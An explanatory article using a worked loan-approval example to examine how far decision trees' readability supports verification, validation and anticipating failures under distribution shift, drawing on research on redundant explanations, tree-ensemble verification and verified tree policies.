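# Do interpretable models such as decision trees support validation and failure anticipation?

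## What is a decision tree, and what does it mean to interpret one?

A decision tree is a model that makes a prediction through a sequence of questions about an input, with each answer determining the next question. Computer scientists and statisticians developed the standard methods for learning trees from data roughly in parallel around the 1980s. Trees and combinations of trees are still among the most widely used tools in machine learning, according to *Decision trees* (Blockeel, Devos and colleagues, 2023).

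Decision trees owe much of their reputation to being readable. They are the usual example of an interpretable model, one whose own structure a person can follow without a separate explanation. The opposite is a black box, whose workings its users cannot see or cannot follow. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman expressed the common view when he wrote, "On interpretability, trees rate an A+". *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) quotes the line to show how old this view is.

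Users often expect to do more with a readable model than follow a single calculation. They also expect to check it, foresee where it will fail, and repair it when it does. How much of this they can do with a decision tree depends on what they can learn by reading it.

### The loan tree

A lender uses a decision tree to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The tree first checks whether the applicant's debt ratio (here, the share of income that goes to debt payments) is above 0.4. If not, it predicts "repays". If so, it checks whether the applicant earns less than 30,000 a year. It predicts "defaults" for applicants who do and "repays" for the others.

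Each question is a split, and both splits here compare one feature with a threshold. The questions stop at the leaves, and everyone who reaches the same leaf gets the same prediction. Applicants with a debt ratio of 0.4 or less reach leaf A. Those with a higher ratio reach leaf B if they earn at least 30,000 and leaf C if they earn less. A path is the sequence of splits from the top of the tree to one leaf.

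A leaf's region is the set of all inputs that reach it. On a chart with debt ratio along the bottom and income up the side, leaf A's region is everything to the left of 0.4, whatever the income. The rest of the chart is split at an income of 30,000, with B's region above and C's below. The three regions cover the chart without overlapping, so every possible applicant reaches exactly one leaf.

### How a learner chooses the splits

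A learning program can build such a tree from past cases by recursive partitioning. It picks the split that best separates the outcomes, divides the cases, and repeats this inside each group until further splitting no longer helps or is impossible. Many programs judge splits by Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a group is. With two outcomes, it is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of defaulters in the group. It is 0 when all cases in the group had the same outcome and 0.5 when half the cases had each outcome.

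Suppose the lender has records of 100 past loans:

| | Income below 30,000 | Income 30,000 or more | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio 0.4 or less | 25 loans, 3 defaults | 35 loans, 3 defaults | 60 loans, 6 defaults |
| Debt ratio above 0.4 | 25 loans, 21 defaults | 15 loans, 3 defaults | 40 loans, 24 defaults |
| All | 50 loans, 24 defaults | 50 loans, 6 defaults | 100 loans, 30 defaults |

The impurity of the whole set is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A split on debt ratio gives a group of 60 with 10 per cent defaults (impurity 0.18) and a group of 40 with 60 per cent defaults (impurity 0.48). The average, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.30, a reduction of 0.12. A split on income gives two groups of 50, one with 48 per cent defaults and the other with 12 per cent. Their weighted average impurity is about 0.355, a reduction of 0.065. Debt ratio therefore goes at the top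 of the tree.

The learner then splits the 40 loans with high debt by income, because this lowers their impurity from 0.48 to about 0.29. The same split would lower impurity by less than 0.001 among the 60 loans with low debt, so the learner leaves them together in leaf A. A real program would test every feature and many thresholds in the same way. Some programs use information gain, a measure from information theory, instead of Gini impurity.

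Each leaf predicts the majority outcome among its cases. Leaf A predicts "repays" and contains 54 repaid loans and 6 defaults. Leaf B also predicts "repays" and contains 12 repaid loans and 3 defaults. Leaf C predicts default and contains 21 defaults and 4 repaid loans. The tree is therefore wrong about 13 of the 100 loans it was built from, but a printed version with one word at each leaf doesn't show these errors.

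The procedure is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best split at each step without accounting for the effect on later splits. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) points out that this can produce a tree that is not the best overall, which matters most when a depth limit allows only a few questions. Searching for the best tree directly takes a lot of computation. Finding the smallest tree that fits a dataset perfectly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

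Splits near the bottom also rest on few cases. Blockeel and colleagues calculate that when only three cases are left, a yes-or-no question unrelated to the outcome still has a one in four chance of separating them perfectly. So a split may reflect a real pattern or an accident of the sample, and slightly different loan records might have produced different splits.

### Four meanings of "interpret"

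Someone who claims to understand the loan tree may mean that they can compute its output by hand, can give the reason for one prediction, know what its features measure in the world, or know why the learner chose these splits. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) divides model transparency into three levels, which only partly match these four meanings.

Computing the output by hand corresponds to Lipton's simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model and step through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan tree needs at most two comparisons. Experiments are needed to show how well people manage with larger trees. Lipton adds that a tree's simulatability can refer to the size of the whole tree or to the length of a single path from top to leaf, which may be short even in a huge tree.

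This scheme has no separate level for the reason behind a single prediction. Most people would give the path as the reason, saying that this applicant got "repays" because her debt ratio is above 0.4 and she earns at least 30,000. The path correctly describes how the tree reached the answer, but that doesn't settle whether it is also the reason for the answer. Blockeel and colleagues list understanding a prediction and understanding the reasoning process behind it as different forms of interpretability.

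Lipton's decomposability comes closest to requiring that a reader know what the features measure. It requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation. "Debt ratio above 0.4" easily meets this requirement, even though the phrase doesn't specify which ratio is meant. Lipton describes credit ratings in which borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before. This works if the ratio compares debt with available credit, but not if it compares debt payments with income. Two lenders could therefore publish identically worded trees that use different ratios. The tree also doesn't show whether applicants state their own income or the lender checks it.

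Understanding why the learner chose these splits falls under what Lipton calls algorithmic transparency, which concerns the learning procedure itself. His example is the linear model, where one can prove that training reaches a unique solution. Greedy tree learning is transparent in the sense that anyone with the table of 100 loans can redo the arithmetic above, but the finished tree does not contain that table. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) distinguish explanations of how a model used the attributes of a case from deeper explanations that also cover how the model came out of its training data and background knowledge. They argue that the deeper kind is the one that may suggest where else a system will make the same mistake. A learner can keep the relevant records for a tree, such as the cases behind each split, but a user who receives only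 the tree does not have them.

So a clerk who knows nothing about lending can simulate the loan tree without error. But he may not know what its features measure or why the threshold is 0.4, and he would need to know both to judge whether the tree suits next year's applicants.

### Redundant conditions in a path

The path to leaf B contains an unnecessary condition. An applicant who earns at least 30,000 reaches leaf B if her debt ratio is above 0.4 and leaf A otherwise. Both leaves predict "repays", so her income alone guarantees the prediction. The tree tests debt first only because the learning algorithm put that split at the top.

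Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, give this an exact form. A set of conditions E is a minimal reason for a prediction if two things hold:

- every possible input that satisfies all the conditions in E gets that prediction;
- no smaller selection from E gives the same guarantee.

A path always meets the first requirement, and it is redundant if it fails the second. One can check for redundancy by comparing the path with every path that leads to a different prediction and finding the conditions on which they conflict. For the path to B, the only such path is the one to C. Both require a debt ratio above 0.4 and they conflict only on income, so the path to B needs its income condition but not its debt condition. The path to C conflicts with the path to A on debt and with the path to B on income, so it needs both of its conditions.

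Redundancy of this kind is common. Izza and colleagues checked trees that two learning programs built from a large collection of public datasets. The first program, Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable models, and they limited its trees to a depth of six questions. On average, 32.1 per cent of the paths in these trees were redundant, compared with 46.9 per cent in trees from the second program, Incremental Tree Induction. In the Interpretable AI tree for the "lending" dataset, 73 per cent of the 23 paths were redundant, and these paths covered 80 per cent of all possible inputs. The share of actual borrowers on these paths could be higher or lower.

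In a longer follow-up, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022), Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva examined 24 trees that other people had published as illustrations in textbooks, surveys and similar works. Every tree had at least one redundant path. Eight of them had three leaves, like the loan tree, and one redundant path each. In four published trees from two programs that search for the best small tree, between 55 and 75 per cent of the paths were redundant, and one path in a tree for tic-tac-toe tested five squares when two were enough to determine the prediction. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reported redundant conditions in every type of tree it examined, including those from the widely used scikit-learn library, though there were signs that optimal trees have fewer.

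A better learning algorithm cannot always avoid unnecessary conditions, as the 2022 paper proves. The function "x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ" is true if at least one of m yes-or-no features is true. If the first feature a tree tests is true, the answer is "true"; otherwise, the tree must still check the remaining features. Any tree that computes the function correctly therefore has a path on which the first m − 1 features tested are false and the last is true. The last condition alone is enough to explain the answer, but the path lists all m. The loan tree is an example with m = 2, since it predicts "repays" if the debt ratio is at most 0.4 or income is at least 30,000.

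The order of the questions is arbitrary in the same way. The lender could ask about income first, predict "repays" for everyone who earns at least 30,000, and ask the rest about debt. Every applicant would get the same prediction as before, but the redundant condition would now be the income condition on the path for low earners with little debt. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, call such trees predictively equivalent and show that the choice between them affects feature importance scores and the handling of missing data. A common importance score adds up the impurity reduction at a feature's splits, so it changes with the order of the questions even though the predictions do not. If a high earner's debt ratio is missing, nobody can follow the original loan tree past its first question, although the tree predicts "repays" for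 every high earner.

Equivalent trees are common. For a dataset on rearrest after release from prison, McTavish and colleagues listed all small trees that perform almost as well as the best one, a collection called the Rashomon set. They found about 12,800 trees on average, but only about 2,100 of them differed in their predictions.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. Their conclusion depends largely on that definition. A path with redundant conditions is still true, since everyone with high debt and an income of at least 30,000 does get "repays" from the loan tree. The harm comes when a reader assumes that every condition on the path mattered, and infers that the applicant's debt counted for or against her. Software can also remove redundant conditions quickly, taking 0.06 seconds on average for an Interpretable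 AI tree. The finding does undermine the habit of treating the printed path as the explanation, with no further work.

### Trees that are hard to read

A tree in which every path has d questions has 2 to the power d leaves, so six questions give 64 leaves and twenty give more than a million. The tree that Incremental Tree Induction built for the lending data was 14 questions deep and had 254 paths. A loan officer can answer 14 questions, but she can hardly keep 254 paths in mind, as she would need to do to know how the tree treats applicants in general. This is why Lipton denies that trees are interpretable by nature and suggests that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

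The number of leaves a tree needs depends on the shape of the pattern as well as its size. Sheh and Monteath give an example with two features, x and y, where the correct answer depends only on whether y is greater than x. The boundary on a chart is a diagonal line, but splits that compare one feature with a threshold can only cut horizontally or vertically, so a tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a square and that the tree cuts the square into n columns, with one horizontal cut in the middle of each column's piece of the diagonal. The tree is wrong in the small triangles between the staircase and the diagonal, which take up 1/(4n) of the square. Such a tree needs 25 columns and 50 leaves to be right 99 per cent of the time, and halving the error doubles the number of leaves.

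A person can read each of those leaves and follow any path to the right output without noticing that the whole tree amounts to testing whether y is greater than x. Sheh and Monteath consider such rules about as informative to a human as the weights of a neural network.

The loan tree avoids a staircase because somebody chose a suitable feature, the debt ratio. A ratio above 0.4 means that debt payments exceed 0.4 times income, and the boundary of that region is a diagonal line on a chart of payments against income. If the lender had recorded only those two amounts, the tree would have needed several splits to approximate the line in steps. Oblique trees, which Blockeel and colleagues describe, can also avoid the staircase. They allow splits on a weighted sum of features, so one split can follow the diagonal, but the resulting questions are harder to put into words.

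A forum post, *Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator*, has a smaller example of the same thing. Small red gems cost $100, big red ones $300, small blue ones $200 and big blue ones $600. A tree needs four leaves to reproduce these prices, and a reader would learn from it that blue adds $100 to a small gem and $300 to a big one. The prices follow a simpler rule, in which blue doubles the price and big triples it. The apparent interaction between colour and size comes from describing multiplication as addition.

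### Verification, validation and failure anticipation

Verification, validation and failure anticipation are easy to confuse once a model is readable. Verification means proving that a model has a stated property for all inputs in a stated range. For example, checking the loan tree's three leaves proves that it never predicts "defaults" for anyone who earns at least 30,000. Validation means finding out whether a model does its job well enough in the conditions where people will use it. For the lender, that depends on how often real applicants repay. Failure anticipation means predicting, before anyone has observed errors, on which inputs or under which conditions the model will go wrong.

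Validation and failure anticipation are hard largely because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the link between input and outcome stays the same. The lender might open a branch in a town with more low earners, who default as often as low earners with the same debt ratio did before. In a conditional shift, the link itself changes. If interest rates rise, an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.35 and an income of 40,000 may be more likely to default than a similar applicant in the old records. Lipton traces the demand for interpretability to such mismatches, where a good score on test data does not establish how well a model will perform in use, so people examine how the model works to learn what the score does not show.

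## What can be proved about a tree from its structure alone?

The best argument for trees is that anyone can list their regions. A tree with three leaves treats all possible applicants in three ways, so checking three cases covers everyone who might apply, including kinds of applicant missing from the lender's records. This check needs no new data, whereas testing covers only the cases that somebody has collected.

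### Checking a requirement region by region

The procedure begins by writing each leaf as a box, meaning an interval for every feature. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute the boxes in one pass down the tree. The top of the tree has a box with no limits, and each split cuts one interval of the box in two. For the loan tree this gives:

| Leaf | Debt ratio | Income | Prediction |
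|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 or less | any | repays |
| B | above 0.4 | 30,000 or more | repays |
| C | above 0.4 | below 30,000 | defaults |

Suppose the lender requires that the tree never classify anyone with a debt ratio of at most 0.3 as a defaulter. These applicants also form a box, with debt ratios up to 0.3 and any income. To check the requirement, we intersect this box with each leaf. It overlaps only leaf A, because B and C contain only debt ratios above 0.4. Leaf A predicts "repays", so the requirement holds for every possible applicant.

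A failed check is also useful because it produces a specific case that breaks the rule. If the lender had set the limit at 0.5, the box would overlap leaf C, and an applicant with a ratio of 0.45 and an income of 25,000 would be a counterexample.

Some requirements compare two inputs. For example, the lender may want a guarantee that higher income never turns "repays" into "defaults". A violation would need two applicants with the same debt ratio, with the lower earner in A or B and the higher earner in C. The lower earner cannot be in A, because A and C have no debt ratio in common. The lower earner cannot be in B either, because everyone in B earns at least 30,000 and everyone in C earns less. The guarantee therefore holds.

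### The smallest change that flips a prediction

An applicant with a debt ratio of 0.45 and an income of 32,000 reaches leaf B, and the tree predicts "repays". The lender may want to know how close she is to the other prediction. Chen and colleagues take every leaf with a different prediction and measure how far each feature would have to move to enter that leaf's box. The only such leaf here is C. Her debt ratio is already in C's range, so only her income has to change, and it must fall by just over 2,000. At her current income, the tree predicts "repays" whatever her debt ratio is.

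When several features have to change, the size of the overall change depends on how one compares them. An applicant with a ratio of 0.35 and an income of 32,000 reaches C only if her ratio rises by more than 0.05 and her income falls by more than 2,000. Chen and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and use the largest change in any single feature. If ratios run from 0 to 1 and incomes from 0 to 100,000, the two changes are 0.05 and 0.02, so the overall size is 0.05. A different income range could give a different size.

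For a single tree, the time this takes is proportional to the number of nodes (splits and leaves), so a computer can do it almost instantly even for trees too large for anyone to understand.

A tree that is easy to check in this way may still be fragile. An applicant with high debt who earns exactly 30,000 gets "repays" but would get "defaults" if she earned one unit less. Any tree with two different predictions has such borders, so no useful tree can guarantee that similar applicants always get the same answer. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about university admissions, where any cut-off grade separates candidates with almost equal grades.

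### Why tree ensembles are harder to check

A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, sends each input to one leaf in each of its trees and adds or averages the values of those leaves. The regions of an ensemble are therefore the overlaps between leaves of different trees. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8^100 ways to pick one leaf per tree, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Most of these combinations are impossible because their boxes don't overlap, but a checker has to find out which ones.

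Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that deciding whether any input gives a sum of trees a positive total is NP-complete. No efficient method is known for NP-complete problems, so none is likely to work in every case here. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of yes-or-no variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause requires at least one of three conditions to hold. For a list of m clauses, they build one small tree per clause, with value 1 if the input satisfies the clause and −m if it doesn't. The trees add up to m if the input satisfies every clause, and to at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 if it breaks any. Finding an input with a positive total therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

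The difficulty depends on the number of features as well as the number of trees. Chen and colleagues show that for K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, the work grows no faster than the smaller of n to the power K and (2Kn) to the power d. With two features, as in the loan example, and 100 trees of eight leaves each, the second expression is 1,600 squared, or about 2.6 million. A computer can handle that easily, but each additional feature multiplies the number by 1,600.

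For larger problems, an approximate method computes a guaranteed minimum, a distance within which no change to the input can flip the prediction. The method merges trees a few at a time, which works because if every two boxes in a group overlap, the whole group shares a region. On nine ensembles trained in the ordinary way, the guaranteed minimum was between 66 and 100 per cent of the smallest change that flips the prediction. On the slowest ensemble, the exact method of Kantchelian and colleagues took 68 minutes per case and the approximate one took 1.3 seconds. On a small ensemble for breast cancer data, the exact method took about a hundredth of a second. Verifying ensembles is therefore often practical, but the running time is hard to predict and the result may be only a lower bound.

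Ensembles may also need the check more. In handwritten digit recognition, Kantchelian and colleagues found that tree ensembles were competitive in accuracy, but that smaller changes to the image flipped their predictions than those of any other model compared, including a neural network. Adding altered digits to the training data at each step then produced the most robust model in the comparison, with no loss of accuracy.

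### The largest disagreement with a trusted model

A lender may find it hard to list everything a model must never do. It may, however, already have a model that it trusts. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose measuring how far a new model can depart from such a reference. With f for the new model, f₀ for the reference and C for the set of inputs that either might meet, the maximum deviation is

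max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x)),

where D measures the gap between two predictions, for example the difference between two probabilities. The reference might be an established credit score, a tree that experts have approved or a model with a long record of use.

If both models are trees, the calculation is exact. Each prediction is constant within a leaf, so it is enough to compare every pair of leaves that overlap. Suppose the lender has long used a tree with one split, which puts the risk of default at 15 per cent for debt ratios up to 0.5 and at 60 per cent above that. The new loan tree can use the share of past defaults in each leaf as its estimate, which gives 10 per cent in A, 20 per cent in B and 84 per cent in C. The gaps, in percentage points, are:

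| New tree | Old tree: ratio 0.5 or less (15%) | Old tree: ratio above 0.5 (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| A (10%) | 5 | no overlap |
| B (20%) | 5 | 40 |
| C (84%) | 69 | 24 |

The maximum deviation is 69 points, for applicants who earn less than 30,000 and have a debt ratio above 0.4 and up to 0.5. The lender can use the calculation to decide where to look, but not to determine which tree is right about these people. Wei and colleagues stress this limitation, since two models may differ because one has captured a useful pattern that the other missed.

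In their case studies, Wei and colleagues compare a small reference tree with an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up one readable curve for each feature. In data on personal incomes, the two models differed most for people with capital losses between 1,598 and 1,759 dollars. The boosting machine's curve dips sharply in that range, although people who report capital losses usually have high incomes. Wei and colleagues consider the dip a possible artefact that deserves investigation.

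The other study used US mortgage applications from 2018, with an eight-leaf tree representing a model that experts had approved. The tree's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on approvals and its accuracy on denials, was 70.9 per cent. Compared with the tree, the new model leaned most towards approval for applicants who had a debt-to-income ratio above 52 per cent but had requested a preapproval. An expert might prefer the tree's decision and reject these applicants as too risky.

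The gap in the opposite direction pointed to a weakness of the tree. One leaf gave everyone who reached it a 65.2 per cent chance of approval, despite large differences between them. Within that leaf, the gap was widest for applicants with incomes of 28,500 dollars or less, a debt-to-income ratio of 52 per cent and a loan at least as large as the value of the property. The new model rated them much lower, and Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer its prediction.

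These findings came from comparing a tree with a different kind of model. When Wei and colleagues compared trees with other trees, the maximum deviation was no larger over all possible inputs than over the test set. For the additive models, searching all possible inputs did find larger deviations. In these datasets, the test set already included the worst disagreement between trees, but confirming this required the exact calculation.

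### Verifying trees that control a system

Proofs can also cover a series of decisions. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a method for training a decision tree to serve as a policy, which is a rule that chooses an action for each state of a system. The tree learns to imitate a neural network that has already learned the task by trial and error, with extra weight on states where a wrong action would have worse consequences. VIPER then runs the tree, labels the states it reaches with the network's actions, and fits a new tree to the enlarged data. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

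One task was a simplified version of Pong, in which a paddle must stop a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that averaged the maximum score over 50 games. Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that the tree could never lose. They argued that if a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within a fixed number of steps, the game goes on forever. Within each region the tree chooses one action and the ball moves in a straight line, so they could write the claim as linear inequalities. They gave these to a solver, a program that either finds values that violate the claim or proves that none exist.

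The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network did not fail from that position, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other failures. They examined the counterexample by hand and found a region where the tree's action was clearly bad. They fixed the problem by adding one split at the top of the tree, with a safer action for that region. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed it. They reran the solver after each repair and proved that the controller never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

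This is failure anticipation, since the proof attempt revealed a losing position that 50 perfect games had not. But the proof required an exact description of how the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues had no such description for the original Atari version of Pong, so they could not prove that their tree would win, even though it also had a perfect score. They measured only how far each of five random states could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state, while a leading tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

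In a third task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, they used a simplified version of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps. They also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the system returns to its resting position after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network it imitated was stable. Both still had perfect scores because the score only required that the pole not fall. To prove stability for small disturbances, they had to train another tree from a different controller.

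The Atari tree had 769 nodes, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER for growing deep trees that people cannot follow. The solver can still check such trees, because it needs only their structure of simple regions.

### Verification in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has concentrated on ensembles and on requirements from particular fields. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, examined models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The data covered 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Kumar stated four requirements:

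- a model must not predict spreading where groundwater is more than 5 metres deep;
- stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk;
- a model must not predict spreading at sites more than 2.5 kilometres from the nearest free face, such as a river bank, when shaking is below 0.35 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity);
- the same must hold in the narrower case where such a site is also almost flat.

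A tree ensemble with 82.5 per cent accuracy violated all four requirements. Test accuracy could hardly have exposed the last two violations, because only four of the 7,291 sites met the conditions of the third requirement and only one met those of the fourth. A common method for scoring feature importance was not a reliable guide to the violations either, because in some counterexamples it ranked the feature responsible last of the four.

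Fixing violations was harder than finding them. Blockeel and colleagues distinguish between imposing a requirement while a model learns and verifying it afterwards, and Kumar did both. Forcing predicted risk to rise with shaking fixed the second requirement but left other violations, and accuracy fell to 69.3 per cent. An explainable boosting machine with such constraints on all four features met three requirements at 67.2 per cent accuracy. None of the 33 models in the study met all four requirements while keeping accuracy above 80 per cent. Kumar treats this loss of accuracy as a consequence of requiring physical consistency. Some of the loss may come from where the thresholds are set, since they are engineering limits for Christchurch and Kumar advises resetting them for other sites.

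Chandra and colleagues looked for a more general fault they call a glitch, in which a small, steady increase in one feature makes the output switch and then switch back. For example, an admissions model might reject grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept 8.65. The loan tree cannot have a glitch, because rising income can only change "defaults" to "repays" and rising debt can only do the reverse. Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete, even when no tree is more than four questions deep. The group's program still handled most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half, and it found glitches in almost every published model they examined. In a model they had trained to detect breast cancer, the predicted chance of malignancy dropped and then recovered as one measure of cell deformity rose slightly. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

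Glitches were introduced partly because ordinary robustness checks also flag sensible behaviour. In one published ensemble, an existing tool found 258 places near test cases where a small change to the input flipped the prediction. In 35 of them, nearby training cases had different outcomes, so a flip was to be expected. In 137, the nearby training cases all had the same outcome, and in the other 86 there were too few to tell.

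Other researchers measure how widespread a problem is, not just whether it exists. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) does this for fairness, and *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) does it for sensitivity, which is whether changing certain features can alter a decision. In the loan tree, changing income alone can alter the prediction for everyone with a debt ratio above 0.4 and for nobody else. That group contained 40 of the 100 past borrowers.

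### What a proof leaves open

Every proof starts from a stated requirement, and a poor model can meet it. A tree with a single leaf that predicts "repays" for everyone would pass both of the lender's checks, because it never classes anyone with low debt as a defaulter and never counts higher income against an applicant. But it would have been wrong about 30 of the 100 past loans, compared with 13 for the loan tree. To exclude such a model, the lender has to add a requirement about accuracy, which can't be checked from the regions alone.

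A proof also holds only for the range of inputs it covers. Bastani and colleagues assumed a minimum vertical speed for the ball and no friction, so their guarantee does not extend to slower balls or other physics. But a range can be too wide. Wei and colleagues note that simple ranges can include impossible people, such as a male wife in the income data, and a large deviation for such a person would be a false alarm.

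Even with a sensible requirement and the right range, the proof covers only what the model predicts, not whether the predictions are correct. If interest rates rise and half of the applicants with debt ratios below 0.3 stop repaying, the loan tree will still classify none of them as defaulters. The proof will remain valid, and the lender will find the losses only in its repayment records.

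## Do the splits show whether a tree will work under new conditions?

A lender that opens a branch in another town sees the new applicants' debts and incomes as soon as they apply, but it doesn't learn whether they repay until months or years later. Before then, it can run the applicants through the loan tree, count how many reach each leaf, and combine those counts with the leaves' past error rates to forecast the tree's error in the new town. The forecast is reliable only if each leaf's error rate stays the same, and neither the splits nor the counts can show whether it will.

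### Splitting a change in error into two parts

Suppose leaf i receives a share pᵢ of the old cases and its prediction is wrong for a fraction eᵢ of them. It receives a share qᵢ of the new cases and is wrong for a fraction fᵢ of those. The tree's old error is the sum of pᵢeᵢ over all leaves, and its new error is the sum of qᵢfᵢ. If we take the difference, then add and subtract the sum of qᵢeᵢ, we get

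new error − old error = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)eᵢ + Σ qᵢ(fᵢ − eᵢ).

The first sum is the effect of cases moving between leaves while each leaf keeps its old error rate. The lender can calculate it from old test results and the new applicants' inputs. The second sum is the effect of error rates changing inside the leaves, and calculating it requires the new applicants' outcomes.

The 100 loans that built the loan tree are a poor source of error rates, because the learner chose the splits to suit them. Suppose instead that the lender tests the tree on 1,000 other loans from its existing branches, and later collects the same figures in the new town:

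| Leaf | Prediction | Old share | Old error | New share | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | repays | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| B | repays | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
| C | defaults | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

The old error rate is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 9 per cent. With the new shares and the old error rates in each leaf, it would be 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 16.5 per cent. But in the new town half of the people in leaf C repay, perhaps because a local employer pays bonuses that the application form leaves out. This raises the leaf's error rate to 50 per cent and the overall rate to 24.5 per cent. The change in shares accounts for 7.5 points of the increase, and the change in leaf C's error rate accounts for the other 8. The lender could have foreseen the rise to 16.5 per cent before making any loans in the town, but not the further rise to 24.5 per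 cent.

The lender may never see outcomes for leaf C. If it rejects everyone the tree classes as a defaulter, it won't find out how many of them would have repaid. To measure this error rate, which matters most here, it would have to lend to some of them anyway.

Even the part the lender can foresee is uncertain. Leaf C's old error rate of 30 per cent comes from 100 loans, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 39 per cent. When four tenths of applicants reach the leaf, that uncertainty moves the forecast by about 3.6 points in either direction, compared with about 0.9 points when a tenth did.

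The sizes of the two parts also depend on which error rates and shares are used to calculate them. If the lender instead applied the new error rates to the movement between leaves and the old shares to the change in error rates, the parts would be 13.5 and 2 points, with the same total. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) deal with this in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* by comparing old and new error rates on a third set of inputs, containing only kinds found in both the old and the new data. Their method works for any model and compares individual inputs, whereas the calculation above compares leaves. One of their examples is a model trained on data from West Virginia and used in Maryland.

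### Changes inside a leaf

A leaf's error rate can change even under covariate shift, when the link between input and outcome stays the same. Suppose half of the old applicants in leaf A had debt ratios below 0.2 and defaulted 2 per cent of the time, while the other half had ratios from 0.2 to 0.4 and defaulted 8 per cent of the time, giving the leaf an error rate of 5 per cent. If three quarters of leaf A's applicants in the new town have the higher ratios, its error rate rises to 6.5 per cent, although people with the same debt ratio are as likely to default as before. This increase falls into the second sum because the tree treats the whole leaf as one group.

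The lender could foresee this by dividing leaf A at a ratio of 0.2 and counting old errors on each side. Importance weighting extends this idea by weighting each old case by how much more common similar inputs have become. Counting by leaf is a coarse version that gives every old loan in leaf C a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and every old loan in leaf A a weight of 0.5. Finer weights capture more of the change, but each is estimated from fewer old cases.

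Some parts of a region may contain no old cases. Leaf B has no upper limit on debt, so the tree predicts "repays" for someone who earns 40,000 and owes more than that each year in debt payments. The printed tree does not show whether the lender ever made such a loan. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of conditional shift is ill-defined when old and new inputs do not cover the same values, because there is no old outcome rate to compare with the new one. It proposes a different measure that one can estimate from samples. Cai and colleagues restrict their comparison to inputs that both datasets contain. Neither approach can supply the missing error rate for leaf B's most indebted applicants.

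### Whether this requires a readable model

The formula works for any model, not just a decision tree, and for any division of the inputs into groups. For example, the lender could sort applicants into the loan tree's three regions, count a neural network's errors in each, and produce the same kind of forecast for the network.

People also use trees to find groups for this purpose. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) describes decision trees fitted to the errors of image classifiers with 1,000 classes. In one test, a leaf counts as useful if its error rate is at least 10 percentage points above the base rate and it contains at least 20 per cent of the failures. These trees describe where the classifiers fail but don't make the classifiers themselves any easier to interpret.

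A readable tree does make the second sum easier to think about. It gives everyone in a leaf the same prediction, so the leaf's error rate is the share of people with the other outcome. For leaf C, the lender needs to know whether more than 30 per cent of low earners with high debts will repay in the new town. Before any loan comes due, someone who knows the local employer might suspect that they will. A neural network could predict "repays" for some of these people and "defaults" for others, so its error would also depend on how well it told them apart. This is probably the best argument that readability helps with failure anticipation, but it depends on knowledge that the tree does not contain.

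The leaves can also be the wrong groups to look at. Suppose self-employed applicants default twice as often as others with the same debt and income, and the tree has no split on employment. If more self-employed people apply, the default rate in leaves A and B will rise, though the share of applicants in each leaf may not change. The lender could foresee this by counting old errors separately for the self-employed, but the tree's splits give it no reason to do so.

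### Tracing changed predictions to the splits

A tree's predictions are easier to track than its errors. The average prediction depends only on how many cases reach each leaf, which depends on how many take each branch at each split. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses this to calculate how much each split contributed to a change in the average prediction.

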